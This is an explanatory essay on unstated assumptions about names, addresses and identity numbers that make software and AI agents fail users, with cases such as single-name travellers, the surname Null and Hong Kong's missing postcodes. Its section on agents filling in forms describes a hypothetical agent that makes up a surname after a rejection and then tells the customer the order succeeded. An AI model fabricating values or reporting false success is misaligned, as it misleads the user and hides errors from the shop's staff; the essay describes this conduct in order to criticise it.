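# Hidden assumptions about names, addresses and identifiers that make AI agents fail their users

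## What a hidden specification assumption is

A hidden specification assumption is a belief about users that a software system depends on, that nobody stated as a condition, and that is false for some of those users. Consider an invented customer, Sulastri, who asks an AI agent to order something from an online shop. The shop's checkout requires a surname and a postal code. Sulastri has neither, because she has a single name, as many people from Java do, and lives in Hong Kong, which has no postal codes. Whoever designed the checkout assumed that every customer has both, probably without realizing it.

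The belief about surnames is unstated and false of some people, and neither they nor the shop's staff learn of it until an order goes wrong. An age limit printed on the checkout page also turns customers away, but it is stated, so a fifteen-year-old knows why the order failed. The belief that every customer was born before today is unstated too, but it does no harm because it is true of everyone.

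An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps by calling software tools. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how to write requirements for such systems, similarly covers multi-step systems that act across other systems and excludes single model calls inside a pipeline, though some practitioners call those agents too. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool (say, `create_order`) and gives a value for each of its fields. The tool's schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields are required, what type of value each takes, and which values each permits. Validation is the check that software runs on the values before acting on them. It usually tests a value's form rather than whether it is true, so a rule that a surname must contain at least one letter rejects a blank but accepts any word. Values that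 pass may end up in a system of record, the database whose entry counts as the official one, such as an airline's booking file.

### How correct software fails a user

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has had a compact account of this type of failure since the 1990s. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate the machine, which is the software that developers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where the software should have its effect. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A specification S describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the environment. Between the two stands K, a set of statements about the environment that are true whatever the machine does. The relation among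 them is

S, K ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows by proof from S and K taken together. S alone is not enough. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to show why. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read some sensors. To get from the one to the other, an engineer needs facts about the equipment, for instance that the car rises a further eight inches after the motor stops. If that figure is wrong, a controller without a single bug will stop the car in the wrong place.

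The surname field has the same structure:

- R: every customer can place an order, and the record carries the customer's true name.
- S: the checkout accepts an order if the surname field holds at least one letter, rejects it otherwise, and stores the entry unchanged.
- K: every customer has a surname and types it into the field.

If K is true of a customer, the proof works. She types her surname, the checkout accepts and stores it, and R holds. The proof fails at the first step for Sulastri. If the field is empty, the checkout rejects the order, and R fails because she cannot buy anything. If the field contains letters, the checkout accepts the order, but R fails because the record now has a surname she does not have. S allows no other outcome. A tester who compared the software with S would find no fault in either case.

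Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes Zave and Jackson's conditions for finishing requirements work. Zave and Jackson require a proof that R follows from K and S, and a proof that K and S do not contradict each other. The second proof is needed because anything follows from a contradiction. The surname belief passes both. The test of whether K is true is much weaker. Someone must have "validated (checked informally)" each statement in K as true of the environment. The person checking will catch the surname belief only if they have met, or can imagine, somebody with one name. Someone must also have written the belief down, which hardly anyone would think to do for a surname field.

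Even a diligent team cannot expect to list every assumption. Jackson warns that any general statement about the environment may have "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases". But a team can test the statements it has. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes a method that starts by negating an assumption and then looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. In his example, a car's handbrake releases when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake may release when the driver doesn't want to move. He suggests that a serious incident with an Airbus A320 landing in the rain at Warsaw may have had a similar origin, in the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when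 the wheels slide on a film of water.

Anyone can confirm in a minute that some customers have no surname, but they first have to recognise that they are assuming every customer has one. This assumption is also harder to notice than the handbrake assumption about vehicles. The handbrake assumption fails on some days for any driver, whereas the surname assumption fails every day for the same few people, so a shop that looks at its overall rate of completed orders may see nothing wrong.

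### Assumptions between components

A checkout is usually several programs. It may pass the order to a payment service, a warehouse and a courier, and an agent adds one more component at the front. In *Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, David Parnas argued that the connections between modules are "the assumptions which the modules make about each other", and that in most systems these go well beyond the calling formats shown in the diagrams. He called it "a highly dangerous oversimplification" to think of the connections as the data that the modules exchange, which is roughly what a schema describes.

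On this view, a schema that lists `last_name` as a required string documents very little of the connection. It leaves out, for instance, that a courier's driver may compare the entry with an identity card. Parnas concluded from his definition that developers can change one module on its own only if the change violates no assumption that other modules make about it. Making the surname optional, the obvious repair for Sulastri, may therefore break something downstream that depends on the field never being empty. The decision to split a name into two fields also tends to be made early. *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), a summary of the 1971 paper in which Parnas first made the argument, includes his observation that early decisions are the hardest to reverse because other parts of the system come to rely on them.

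Parnas had in mind teams dividing up a single project. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) looked at ready-made parts from different sources. In *Architectural mismatch*, they argued that such parts are hard to combine because each carries implicit assumptions about its surroundings, which either do not match the actual surroundings or conflict with the assumptions of other parts. According to lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Another motivation*, the team had tried to assemble a set of design tools from four existing components: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for calls between programs, and a system for coordinating tools through events. The components worked but did not fit together. This evidence comes from one project, but in a follow-up subtitled *Why Reuse is Still So Hard*, Garlan and colleagues judged that the problem had outlasted large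 changes in the nature of software.

Sulastri's order could fail in both ways they describe. The surname field does not match the world, because some people have only one name. The parts would conflict if the shop, after complaints from people like her, began storing single names in the first-name field and leaving the surname empty while the courier's software still rejected empty surnames. Each company could then show that its own program was correct. According to course notes for the University of Mississippi's *Engr 660*, designers seldom document such assumptions and often do not acknowledge them. A developer who connects an agent to the courier's tool may therefore have only the schema to consult.

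### Format mismatch and unrepresentable value

When a tool rejects a user's details, or accepts them but cannot use them, there may be one of two causes. The first is a format mismatch, where the user's true value could have been written in the required form but wasn't. For example, Sulastri might give her city in Chinese characters when the tool recognises only English place names. The agent can fix this by writing "Hong Kong", which is both true and acceptable to the tool.

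*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on multilingual tool calling in which models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but then made the mistake of copying a value into the tool call in the user's language. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for agents running on Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents also made errors in English, so the relevant figure is the rise, not the total. The error rate in Chinese ranged from 28.5% to 49.5% across the five models compared, so the choice of model makes a considerable difference.

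A value is unrepresentable when no entry the system accepts is true of the user. Sulastri, for example, has no surname. The surname field accepts any string of letters but can't be left blank, so every entry it accepts is false.

In a format mismatch, the system would accept an entry that is true of the user, but the agent has submitted one it doesn't accept. With an unrepresentable value, the system accepts no true entry. A more capable model can fix a format mismatch, because finding the right entry is a matter of knowledge and care, but it can't fix an unrepresentable value. Greater capability may even do harm in that case, since a better model can produce a more plausible surname, and a plausible false entry is harder to spot later.

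Jackson's lift example is a close parallel. Suppose the building's owner wants a request for a floor cancelled whenever the passenger who made it gets out early. No controller can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the signals it receives don't identify which passenger pressed which button. Jackson concludes that the problem does not belong to software development, and that someone has to change the environment. He also points out that what counts as environment depends on who is building what. For the developer of an agent, the shop's checkout is as much a part of the environment as Hong Kong's addresses. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) applies S, K ⊢ R to language-model agents and proposes supplying an agent with knowledge about its domain when it acts. Sulastri's agent would then know that Hong Kong has no postal codes, but the checkout would still reject an order without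 one.

Which of the two cases applies depends on what a field means, and the schema may leave that open. Zave and Jackson use the word "designation" for the informal description of what a formal term refers to in the world, according to *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary based on their paper. If the shop's documentation designates `last_name` as the customer's family name, Sulastri has no true entry. If it instructs people with one name to enter that name in both fields, "Sulastri" is a true entry under that rule, and an agent that leaves the field blank has made only a format mismatch. The validation code is identical in both cases. The shop has to make the rule about single names, though, and the companies that read its records have to share it. An agent that adopts the same convention on its own is guessing how the courier will read the label.

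### What changes when an agent fills in the form

People with one name had trouble with forms that require a surname long before AI agents existed. Some typed a full stop, a title or the same name twice, so databases already contained false surnames. But these people had seen the rejection and chosen the false entry themselves, so they could mention it when the driver asked for identification, or ring the shop to complain.

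The form's designers relied on her for this without noticing. K in the surname example also included the assumption that customers type their own surname into the field. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of assumption an expectation, meaning that it prescribes how some part of the world should behave but the machine cannot enforce it. When an agent fills in the form, a language model has to meet the expectation instead. The model receives the rejection as text and can respond with another tool call before Sulastri knows anything has happened. It may stop and ask her, or it may make up a surname because the field requires one. An entry made up for this reason is a fabricated value.

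Park names two habits of agents that make this outcome more likely. Agents often fill gaps in incomplete input with guesses, and they may treat a successful call to another system as proof that the task is done, without checking what changed. Park argues this on engineering grounds and illustrates the proposed remedy with two case studies, including one of a business travel agent, but does not measure how often either habit occurs. Both habits appear in Sulastri's order. The agent guesses a surname, the checkout accepts it, and the agent tells her that the parcel is on its way. This is a silent failure, in which the system reports success although the recorded details or the action are wrong. She may learn of it only when a driver refuses to give her the parcel because the name on it doesn't match the "Sulastri" on her identity card.

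The shop also loses evidence that K is false. A customer who complains about a rejected name gives the staff that evidence. When an agent gets past the field on its second attempt, the staff see only a completed order that looks like it came from a customer with a surname, unless someone keeps and reads a log of the rejected attempts.

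## Listing false assumptions about people's names

Public complaints about forms can alert designers to kinds of names they have never encountered. The best-known collection is *Falsehoods Programmers Believe About Names*, which Patrick McKenzie (2010) wrote after several years as a programmer in Japan. It was prompted by a blog post from the same day, *Your last name contains invalid characters*, in which Graham-Cumming (2010) objected to web forms that gave him that message because of his hyphen. The forms couldn't handle hyphens, but the message described the problem as a fault in his name. That wording matters more when an AI agent reads it, because an agent that takes it literally will try to correct the name.

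McKenzie lists 40 beliefs and calls all of them wrong. He reports that he answers to any of six "full" names and that many systems accept none of them. He gives almost no cases, though, only an offer to introduce doubters to people whose names disprove each belief. The list is therefore a set of claims to check. It is also awkward to hold against a schema, because it is a list of beliefs and a schema contains rules. Sorting the beliefs by the rule that enforces them makes it easier to use:

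| Rule | Beliefs on McKenzie's list | What to look for in the schema or code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Everyone has a fixed number of names, in a fixed order, including a family name | Required first-name and last-name fields; code that splits a full name at a space |
| Permitted characters | Names use one character set, often plain unaccented letters, and contain no digits | Patterns that allow only A to Z; conversion to capitals |
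| Length | Names fit within a certain space | Minimum and maximum lengths; printed cards with less room than the database |
| Uniqueness | No two people share a name, and each person has only one | Code that finds or overwrites a record by name |
| Stability | Names never change, or change only at certain events | Names that nobody can edit; comparison with old documents |
| Reserved words | A list of forbidden words contains nobody's name | Blocked words; special treatment of "null", "test" or "Mr" |

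A few of the beliefs, such as that a system will never have to handle a name from China, fit no row. They are about who the users are, and they help explain why nobody questioned the rules. For each rule, a checker should also record what the software does with a name that breaks it. Somebody finds out if the software rejects the name, but if it shortens or misreads the name, it may fail silently.

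### Number of parts

A form that requires a given name and a surname excludes people like Sulastri and people whose passports don't divide their name in two. The requirement often comes from software that existed before the form. Willison (2010) responded to McKenzie's list by pointing out that Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had the distinction between first and last names built into its login system.

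Saurabh Kumar's passport gives "Saurabh Kumar" as his given name and leaves the surname blank. Elliott Advocacy's *The $1,863 mistake*, written by the head of a consumer organisation that took up his case, reports that Expedia's form required a last name when he booked a flight to India, so he entered Saurabh as the first name and Kumar as the last. He had done this before and flown with American Airlines without trouble. This time Porter Airlines, which operated the first leg from Toronto, compared his ticket with his passport and refused him a boarding pass. Porter told him that only Qatar Airways, which had issued the ticket, could approve a correction, but Qatar's policy ruled out corrections when several airlines operate the flights. Kumar paid $1,863 for a one-way replacement and later recovered $840 of the $1,497 he had paid for his original return ticket.

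Kumar only moved one word from one field to another, which is a smaller change than if an agent made up a surname for Sulastri. His earlier trip is also a warning for anyone testing an agent, since a workaround that one airline accepts may fail when another airline compares the same entry with a passport.

Airlines have conventions for these passengers, but they differ. According to Elliott Advocacy, the usual one is to enter LNU, for "last name unknown", in the surname field. Qatar Airways' *Passengers with Single-Word Name* instead puts the single name in the surname field, followed by FNU, for "first name unknown", so a passenger called James becomes JAMES/FNU MR. Air Canada's *Surname and Given Name* also uses FNU, but warns that the United Arab Emirates refuses entry to people whose documents bear only one name and doesn't accept FNU as a second. The country requires two names separated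 by a space, in whichever field they appear. Kumar's passport would apparently meet that requirement, although it did not fit Expedia's form. Sulastri's would fail both, and she would still be refused entry if an airline changed its software to accept her name.

A placeholder such as FNU is a false entry with an agreed meaning, so it works only among people who know that meaning. The U.S. Department of State's *9 FAM 41.113 Procedural Notes*, in text from 2011, and its *9 FAM 403.9* (2024) both give instructions to enter FNU for visa applicants who have only a surname. Other offices have copied the placeholder as though it were a name. ABC10, a California television station, reported on an Afghan family whose visas listed a daughter as "FNU Sana" and split a son's compound first name into a first and a last name. The errors spread from the visas to green cards and later documents. To correct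 them, the family had to file in court, publish a notice in a newspaper for four weeks and wait for a hearing.

Offices may also disagree on the placeholder. Abhijit Sunil, a student whose passport has no surname, became "FNU Abhijit Sunil" on his university's immigration form, while the visa office used his father's name as his surname. The Social Security office followed the university's version, and the driving licence office then told him that his Social Security card had to match his visa. The Social Security Administration's *Entering other Names of NH in SSNAP* (2024) has a better rule. Staff process the request in the applicant's single name and record FNU separately, among the other names the person has used, unless the applicant insists on having it on the card.

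A placeholder can also make the person given it look suspicious. In September 2025 US authorities arrested a lorry driver in Oklahoma whose New York licence read "No Name Given Anmol". The Department of Homeland Security said he had entered the country illegally, according to NewsNation's *ICE arrests trucker with New York license issued to ‘No Name Given’*. New York officials said he was a legal immigrant with permission to work and that the label was standard for people with single names, according to *Viral license claim falls apart under scrutiny* (2025). Critics quoted in HSToday's *‘No Name Given’ Licenses Face Federal Crackdown After Oklahoma Sweep* took the label as evidence that the state had not verified his identity. Homeland Security called him "Anmol Anmol", apparently following a different convention of repeating the single name.

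### Permitted characters

Many name fields accept little besides the letters A to Z, which excludes hyphens, apostrophes, accented letters and every non-Latin script. The State Department's visa fields, for example, take no hyphens or accents. Hackaday's *Why Names Break Systems* traces such limits partly to ASCII, an early code with 128 characters, and describes Luke O'Sullivan, who had to fly under a name that was not his legal one. Miroslav Šedivý, a software engineer quoted in Language Log's *Annals of Artificial Stupidity*, found that German companies tended to drop the first and last letters of his surname. He runs a Twitter account called "Your Name Is Invalid", where he reposts complaints at least five times a week.

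Most of these cases are format mismatches. "OSULLIVAN" is a recognisable form of O'Sullivan, and an airline may accept it as correct. But a rare Chinese character may have no acceptable substitute. In 2009 The New York Times reported that Beijing officials had told a woman named Ma Cheng to change her name because their computers couldn't handle the character for "Cheng" on a new identity card. Latin letters would not have helped, because the card had to show her name in Chinese.

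### Length

Janice Keihanaikukauakahihuliheekahaunaele's surname has 35 letters and an okina, a mark in the Hawaiian alphabet, but Hawaii's driving licences had room for only 35 characters. McAvoy (2013) reported in *US woman's 35-letter surname too long for driver's license* that the county issued her a licence and an identity card with the last letter of her surname cut off and her first name missing. Nothing on either card showed that her name was incomplete.

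The state then raised the limits to 40 characters each for first and last names. *Hawaii woman with long last name gets new ID cards* credits her campaign, while the Hawaii Department of Transportation's *Expanded Character Limits Established for Driver’s License & State ID Cards* (2013) attributes the change to new national standards and doesn't mention her. Her surname now fits with four characters to spare, but a surname longer than 40 characters still wouldn't fit.

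Minimum lengths exclude people too. *Names make computers go crazy* (2017) describes Stephen O, a South Korean living in Virginia, who had several credit card applications rejected because local banking systems couldn't record a one-letter surname. The rule was presumably meant to stop people entering initials. Neatorama (2015) describes a library application that required at least three letters, so it rejected two-letter Vietnamese surnames. Air Canada's remedy for one-letter surnames is to double the letter, so a passenger whose family name is Y may travel as YY. It advises passengers to ask any other airline on the ticket whether it will accept the booking.

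### Uniqueness

Software that identifies people by name will mix up people who share one. In *Same names, one PNR*, CzeSEN describes flying Emirates with his father, who has the same first and last names, on one booking (a PNR, or passenger name record). When the son entered his passport number at online check-in, the system deleted his father's, and entering the father's deleted the son's. The software seems to have told passengers apart by first and last name alone. This is a single forum post, but an agent could easily miss the fault it describes. Each entry might return a success message, and the agent would have to reread the whole booking to discover that one number was gone.

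The belief that each person has exactly one name causes trouble when a company enforces it. In 2014 Facebook suspended the accounts of drag performers who used their stage names, because its policy required real names. Friends and audiences knew the performers by their stage names, and the performers weren't using them to hide. Facebook later apologised.

### Stability

People change their names when they marry or divorce, and for many other reasons. A system that compares a current name with an old document may treat one person as two. The Idaho Transportation Department's *Add the Star*, a guide to applying for a licence that meets federal identity rules, requires documents that link every name change since birth and does not accept photocopies. Anyone who has lost the certificate from an earlier marriage has to replace it first.

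The applicant may not have made the change. A commenter on One Mile at Time's *Air India Blocks Passenger From Booking Ticket With Real Last Name* wrote that his grandfather had removed two letters from the family's Dutch surname fifty years earlier. When the commenter lost a passport, he spent a couple of years exchanging documents with officials before he could renew it. An agent could create a similar discrepancy by filling in a form from a stored profile that still has a former name.

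### Reserved words

McKenzie's list includes the false assumption that no one's name appears in a dictionary of bad words, but it has no entry for words that have a special meaning only in software. The best known is "null", which programmers use to mark a missing value. A program should be able to distinguish that marker from the surname Null. Programs can confuse the two when one system writes a missing value as text and another reads it back, and some forms reject the word.

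Nontra Null had taken her husband's surname and was waiting for a visa to attend a wedding in India in 2014. She recalled the consulate telling her that its computer couldn't process her last name, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *When your last name is Null nothing works properly* (Ingram, 2025). TechSpot's *People named "Null" are being punished by computers in the weirdest ways* describes Morgan Null, whose internet provider had taken her payments for months but at first refused to cancel her service because her account had no surname on file. A system may therefore accept a name at sign-up but reject it when the customer tries to cancel. Christopher Null, quoted by Neatorama, often gets past such checks by adding a full stop to his surname.

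Joseph Tartaro, a security consultant, registered the Californian licence plate "NULL" in the hope that computers would discard his fines. According to The Irish Times' *€10,700 in speeding tickets after invisibility test goes wrong*, a database linked the plate to his address after his first parking ticket. He then received more than $12,000 in fines for cars whose plates nobody had recorded. Schneier (2019), in *License Plate "NULL"*, adds that Tartaro got rid of the initial fines, but the company running the database had not fixed the fault and new fines kept arriving.

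Airline systems have reserved words too. Points with Crew's *Unusual name causes boarding pass drama* quotes a traveller, Amr Eladawy, whose first name often reached airlines as "A" when he booked through an agency. Airline bookings attach the title to the end of the first name, so his full entry is ELADAWY/AMRMR. If the agency leaves out the title and sends ELADAWY/AMR, older software reads the last two letters as "Mr" and removes them. The agencies insisted they had sent "Amr", the airlines insisted they had received "A", and both were probably right. One commenter suggests always including the title. If that works, the problem is a format mismatch that an agent could fix if it knew the rule.

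Passengers with the surname Sample may have no such fix at Air India. A reader with that surname complained to One Mile at a Time that he couldn't book by any route, and the blog got an error when it tried the name on the airline's website. The airline probably blocks the word to keep test bookings out, though it has not confirmed this. One channel the reader tried dropped him from the booking and issued a ticket only to his wife, so an agent that checked just whether a ticket existed would have reported success.

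### Whether strict rules prevent more errors than they cause

Designers can reply that most digits in a name field are slips of the finger, and that a rule against them catches many more mistakes than it excludes people. That is probably true of digits, but whether it justifies the rule depends on what each type of error costs. Suppose a share *t* of the entries a rule blocks are true names and the rest are mistakes. Let *a* be the cost of letting a mistake through and *b* the cost of turning away a true name. Blocking is better than accepting everything only if

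(1 − *t*)*a* > *tb*

If one in every hundred blocked entries is a true name, blocking is worthwhile as long as a wrongful rejection does less than 99 times as much harm as an uncaught mistake. For a newsletter, an uncaught mistake means a misspelt greeting, and a wrongful rejection means a lost reader. For a flight, both can be serious, because a mistyped name can keep a passenger off the plane, just as Kumar's split name did. The designers' argument is strongest for services like flights, but strict checks also do the most harm there. Fox News' *When you're cursed with a name that computers can't handle* quotes the BBC's observation that more important services tend to have stricter name controls.

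The formula still overstates the benefit of strict rules because it counts every blocked mistake as prevented, when some people respond to a rejection by entering something else that is false. Kumar's split surname and Christopher Null's full stop both resulted from a check, and a company's statistics would count both as valid entries. A rule about form also misses many ordinary typos, such as "Smiht", which contains only permitted letters. A designer can instead have the form show an odd entry to the customer and ask whether it is correct, rather than blocking it or accepting it without comment. This would catch many of the same mistakes and exclude nobody who answers yes.

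The value of *t* varies between services, and a company can estimate it only by examining a sample of the entries it rejects. It is probably higher when an agent fills in the form. An agent that copies a name from a profile doesn't hit the wrong key, so a larger share of the odd names it submits is likely to be real. This calculation doesn't cover security, which is a separate reason for restricting characters.

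Strict record matching can affect some groups more than others, as Georgia's voter registration shows. The state's "exact match" rule held up an application if its details differed from driving licence or Social Security records, even by a hyphen. In October 2018 the Associated Press found about 53,000 applications on hold. Nearly 70% were from Black applicants, though the state's population was about 32% Black. Applicants on hold could still vote if they showed suitable photo identification, so 53,000 is not a count of lost votes. State officials blamed the disparity on carelessly completed forms from a registration drive. But comparing two records doesn't show which one is wrong, so a clerk's old typing error could hold up someone who had filled in the application correctly.

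### What the standards advise

Guidance for people who design forms favours fewer rules. According to Slashdot's *Names That Break Computers*, when the BBC asked McKenzie about names, he recommended a 2011 article by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. That article, *Personal names around the world*, tells designers to ask first whether they need separate name fields, and advises against setting tight length limits or assuming that a one-letter name is an initial. The names pattern in the British government's GOV.UK Design System similarly recommends a single field for the full name unless a service needs the parts. With one field, Sulastri could enter her name truthfully, but the shop would still have to agree with its courier on how to pass it on.

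DIN 91379, a German standard from 2022, specifies which letters and combinations of letters software must handle to process names in Europe. A system that follows it can record Šedivý correctly, as a legal right to a correctly recorded name may require. But the core of the standard is the Latin alphabet, so it would not have helped Ma Cheng.

Passports, by contrast, must restrict how names are written, because machines at every border have to read them. Doc 9303, the passport standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), allows only the letters A to Z and a filler symbol for names in the machine-readable lines at the bottom of the data page. Apostrophes disappear, hyphens become fillers, and accented letters become plain ones. The name field has 39 positions, and the issuing country shortens names that don't fit. A name that can't be divided goes whole into the first part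 of the field, and the second part stays empty. The standard therefore doesn't need FNU ("first name unknown"), which exists because other systems require a second name.

A system that books flights needs both the name as its owner writes it and the name as it appears in the passport's machine-readable lines. Storing only the passport version loses information, since nobody can tell from SEDIVY which letters had accents. McKenzie's list includes this mistake as the belief that an algorithm can convert names and reverse the conversion without loss. ICAO permits more than one conversion for some letters, such as Ñ, so an agent should copy the passport version from the passport instead of deriving it from the original name.

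## Listing false assumptions about addresses, identifiers and formats

Addresses vary at least as much as names, and no document gives the approved form of an address the way a passport does for a name. In *Universal POST\*CODE® DataBase*, the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the United Nations agency that coordinates postal services, counts more than 200 address formats and at least 20 scripts. The checklist for names extends to addresses and to the identity numbers, phone numbers and dates that agents fill in.

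### Places without postal codes

Hong Kong considered postal codes and decided against them. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ15*, a written reply to a legislator in 2003, gives the reasons. Codes elsewhere typically identify a building or street, but in a city of tower blocks such codes would not sort letters into delivery order, so each of 2.5 million flats and offices would need its own. A code that described the location could run to 15 digits, while a random one would need eight, including a digit to catch typing errors, and officials doubted that people would memorise it. The model address in the UPU's *Hongkong, China* (2025) has a flat and floor, a building, a street, a district and "HONGKONG", but no postal code or state.

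Foreign forms ask for a code anyway, and Sulastri's agent would find plenty of advice on what to enter. Pic-Time's *What Postcode should I use When Shipping to Hong Kong?*, a help page for an online shop platform, acknowledges that Hong Kong has no postcodes and tells buyers to enter 999077. ReadyToShip, a maker of shipping software, gives the same number for parcels sent through Australia Post. Fuuffy, a logistics company, suggests zeros. FreightAmigo publishes a table of district codes, such as 999106 for North Point, although no such system exists.

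The UPU's *General Addressing Issues* lists the number 999077 for mail from mainland China to Hong Kong. On other routes it is a placeholder, like FNU in an airline booking. If the shop's instructions prescribe it, the agent can enter it honestly. The district codes are worse than zeros because they look like real information and a warehouse might try to sort by them.

Official data can mislead a developer too. The UPU's list of countries that "require postal codes" includes Hong Kong, so a checkout that imported the list would reject the UPU's own model address for Hong Kong. Gabon and Comoros are on both that list and the list of countries that do not require codes. The UPU also says the world's longest postcodes have ten characters, but its table of lengths includes an eleven-character format for Ghana, so a ten-character database column would cut off the last digit.

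According to Ship&amp;co's *About Hong Kong zip code and address format*, DHL, FedEx and UPS recognise only "Hong Kong Island", "Kowloon" and "New Territories" as city names in Hong Kong. Entering "Hong Kong" in the city field is a format mismatch for those carriers. An agent can fix it if it knows which of the three areas Sulastri lives in.

Lists of countries without postcodes also go out of date. Ireland had no national postcode until it introduced Eircode in July 2015, so forms that required one excluded most Irish addresses. Fuuffy's page still lists Ireland as a country without postcodes. A developer who followed it and hid the postcode field for Irish customers would now lose the most useful part of the address, because each address has its own Eircode, while rural neighbours may share every other line. Most Eircodes begin with a letter and two digits, but those in one part of Dublin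 begin with D6W, so a check that allows only the usual pattern would reject them.

Ireland is part of a wider shift toward postcodes. *Introduction of Postcode System in Hong Kong*, a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper from around 2000, cited a UPU count of 52 postal administrations with postcodes. The UPU now counts around 130 countries with them. The two counts may use different definitions, but a rule written from the older list would be wrong for many places today.

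### Streets, buildings and people without an address

Costa Rica has five-digit postcodes, but each covers a whole district. Many people describe where they live by distance and direction from a landmark, such as 200 metres south of the church. Some landmarks no longer exist, such as the fig tree that people in San Pedro, near the capital, still use to give directions. "A hundred metres" often means one block, whatever its length, so an agent that converts the description into map coordinates may send a driver to the wrong house. A customer with such an address can't truthfully complete a form that requires a street name and a house number, unless the shop allows a description in the street field.

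Most streets in Japan have no names. A Japanese address narrows from prefecture to city, district, numbered section, block and building. Building numbers may follow the order of construction instead of the order along the street. These parts don't correspond to "street" and "house number", although a carrier may accept the section, block and building numbers on the street line, written as "2-11-3". An agent that adds a nearby road's name makes the address worse.

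One place may also have two correct addresses. *Falsehoods Programmers Believe*, a collection of lists in the style of McKenzie's, includes the belief that places have only one official address. The UPU gives a counterexample in Jungholz, an Austrian village with an Austrian postcode, 6691, and a German one, 87491. Mail posted in Germany should carry the German code and name Germany as the country, while mail from anywhere else should carry the Austrian code and name Austria. Similarly, Büsingen, a German town, has a Swiss code for mail from Switzerland. The correct entry therefore depends on where the parcel is sent from, which a customer's stored profile cannot contain.

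Countries also change. *Frank's Compulsive Guide to Postal Addresses*, a long-running international reference, keeps its sections on the former Soviet Union and Yugoslavia as a record of how much work it took to convert old addresses.

Some people have no address that a form would recognise, because they live in a settlement without street names or have no fixed home. The Universal Postal Union (UPU) runs an initiative called "Addressing the world" to give everyone an address. Others receive mail only at a post office box, which the UPU's Hong Kong sheet shows as a complete address with no street or building. Many checkouts refuse boxes because couriers can't deliver to them, and this restriction is a hidden assumption if the page doesn't mention it.

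### What the address standards provide

The UPU's main answer to this variety is a standard called S42, which has a general list of address elements and a template for each participating country. To create a template, a country submits 20 to 50 sample addresses covering every format its postal operator recommends. Experts divide each address into elements, so "12 Main Street" becomes a street number, a street name and a street type. A program then reassembles the elements and compares the results with the originals, and the country approves the template. Each template specifies the layout and which elements are mandatory or optional, information a checkout needs in order to leave out the postcode for some countries.

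Templates exist only for countries that have taken part. For other countries, an address-entry tool that the UPU (2020) offers to businesses follows each country's ordinary postal rules. It shows the chosen country's address fields, in a local language or in Latin letters, and checks the entry as the customer types. It warns the customer if something looks wrong, but the customer can "force the input". This override suits someone who knows their own address better than the database does, but it is riskier with an agent, which may force through its own mistake.

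S42 covers what the postal operator needs. A shop's payment service may still require a postcode to check a bank card, and a courier may still refuse an order without one.

### Numbers that identify people

Databases use numbers to tell people apart. This works if everyone has a number, nobody shares one, each number stays with the same person, and the software can store it. People tend to check the last condition least, because they assume that anything called a number contains only digits. Hong Kong identity card numbers start with a letter, and the final check character can also be the letter A, so a digits-only field can't store Sulastri's number correctly.

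Phone numbers break the belief in permanence. According to the US Federal Communications Commission, people give up or lose about 35 million American numbers a year. Carriers can give a number to someone else after 45 days. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, studied the consequences at Princeton University. They sampled 259 numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to new customers and found that:

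- 215 (83%) had belonged to someone before and were open to at least one of three attacks on the previous owner;
- 171 (66%) were still linked to an account on at least one of six popular websites, including Amazon, Google and PayPal;
- 100 (39%) led to leaked login details that could help a new owner break into an account protected by text-message codes.

The researchers chose blocks in which most numbers seemed to have had an owner, as an attacker would, so these rates are not estimates for all available numbers. In a comparison sample of 259 numbers from blocks that might be new, people-search websites had entries for 97, compared with 171 in the main sample, according to Princeton University's summary of the study.

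Lee and Narayanan also monitored 200 recycled numbers they had obtained. Within a week, nearly 10% had received sensitive calls or messages meant for a previous owner. This finding is the most relevant to agents because it involves no attacker. If Sulastri's stored profile contains an old number, an agent can copy it perfectly and the shop will text her delivery code to a stranger. The number's new owner may also be unable to register on a website that allows one account per number. Email addresses carry a similar risk. At the time of the study, Yahoo and Microsoft let new users take the usernames of inactive accounts, while Google did not.

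### Welfare payments and Aadhaar

The assumption that everyone has a working identity number is most harmful when people need one to get food. India's Aadhaar scheme gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. Several states made it a condition for subsidised food, partly to remove invented "ghost" households from the rolls. But a ration card without a matching Aadhaar number may belong to a real family if an official mistyped the number or never linked it. The two records also describe different things, since a ration card covers a household and an Aadhaar number belongs to one person.

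*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measures the effects of stricter identity requirements with randomised and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The requirements included biometric checks, so mismatched ID numbers do not explain all of these losses.

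In the state of Jharkhand, a survey by the same economists found that close to 88% of the ration cards officials deleted between 2016 and 2018 belonged to genuine households, as The Wire reported. This figure gives a real value for *t*, the share of blocked entries that are genuine, in the earlier test of strict name rules. With *t* at 0.88, deletion is worthwhile only if leaving a false card in use does more than about seven times as much harm as taking away a genuine one. That is hard to believe when a poor family needs its card to get grain.

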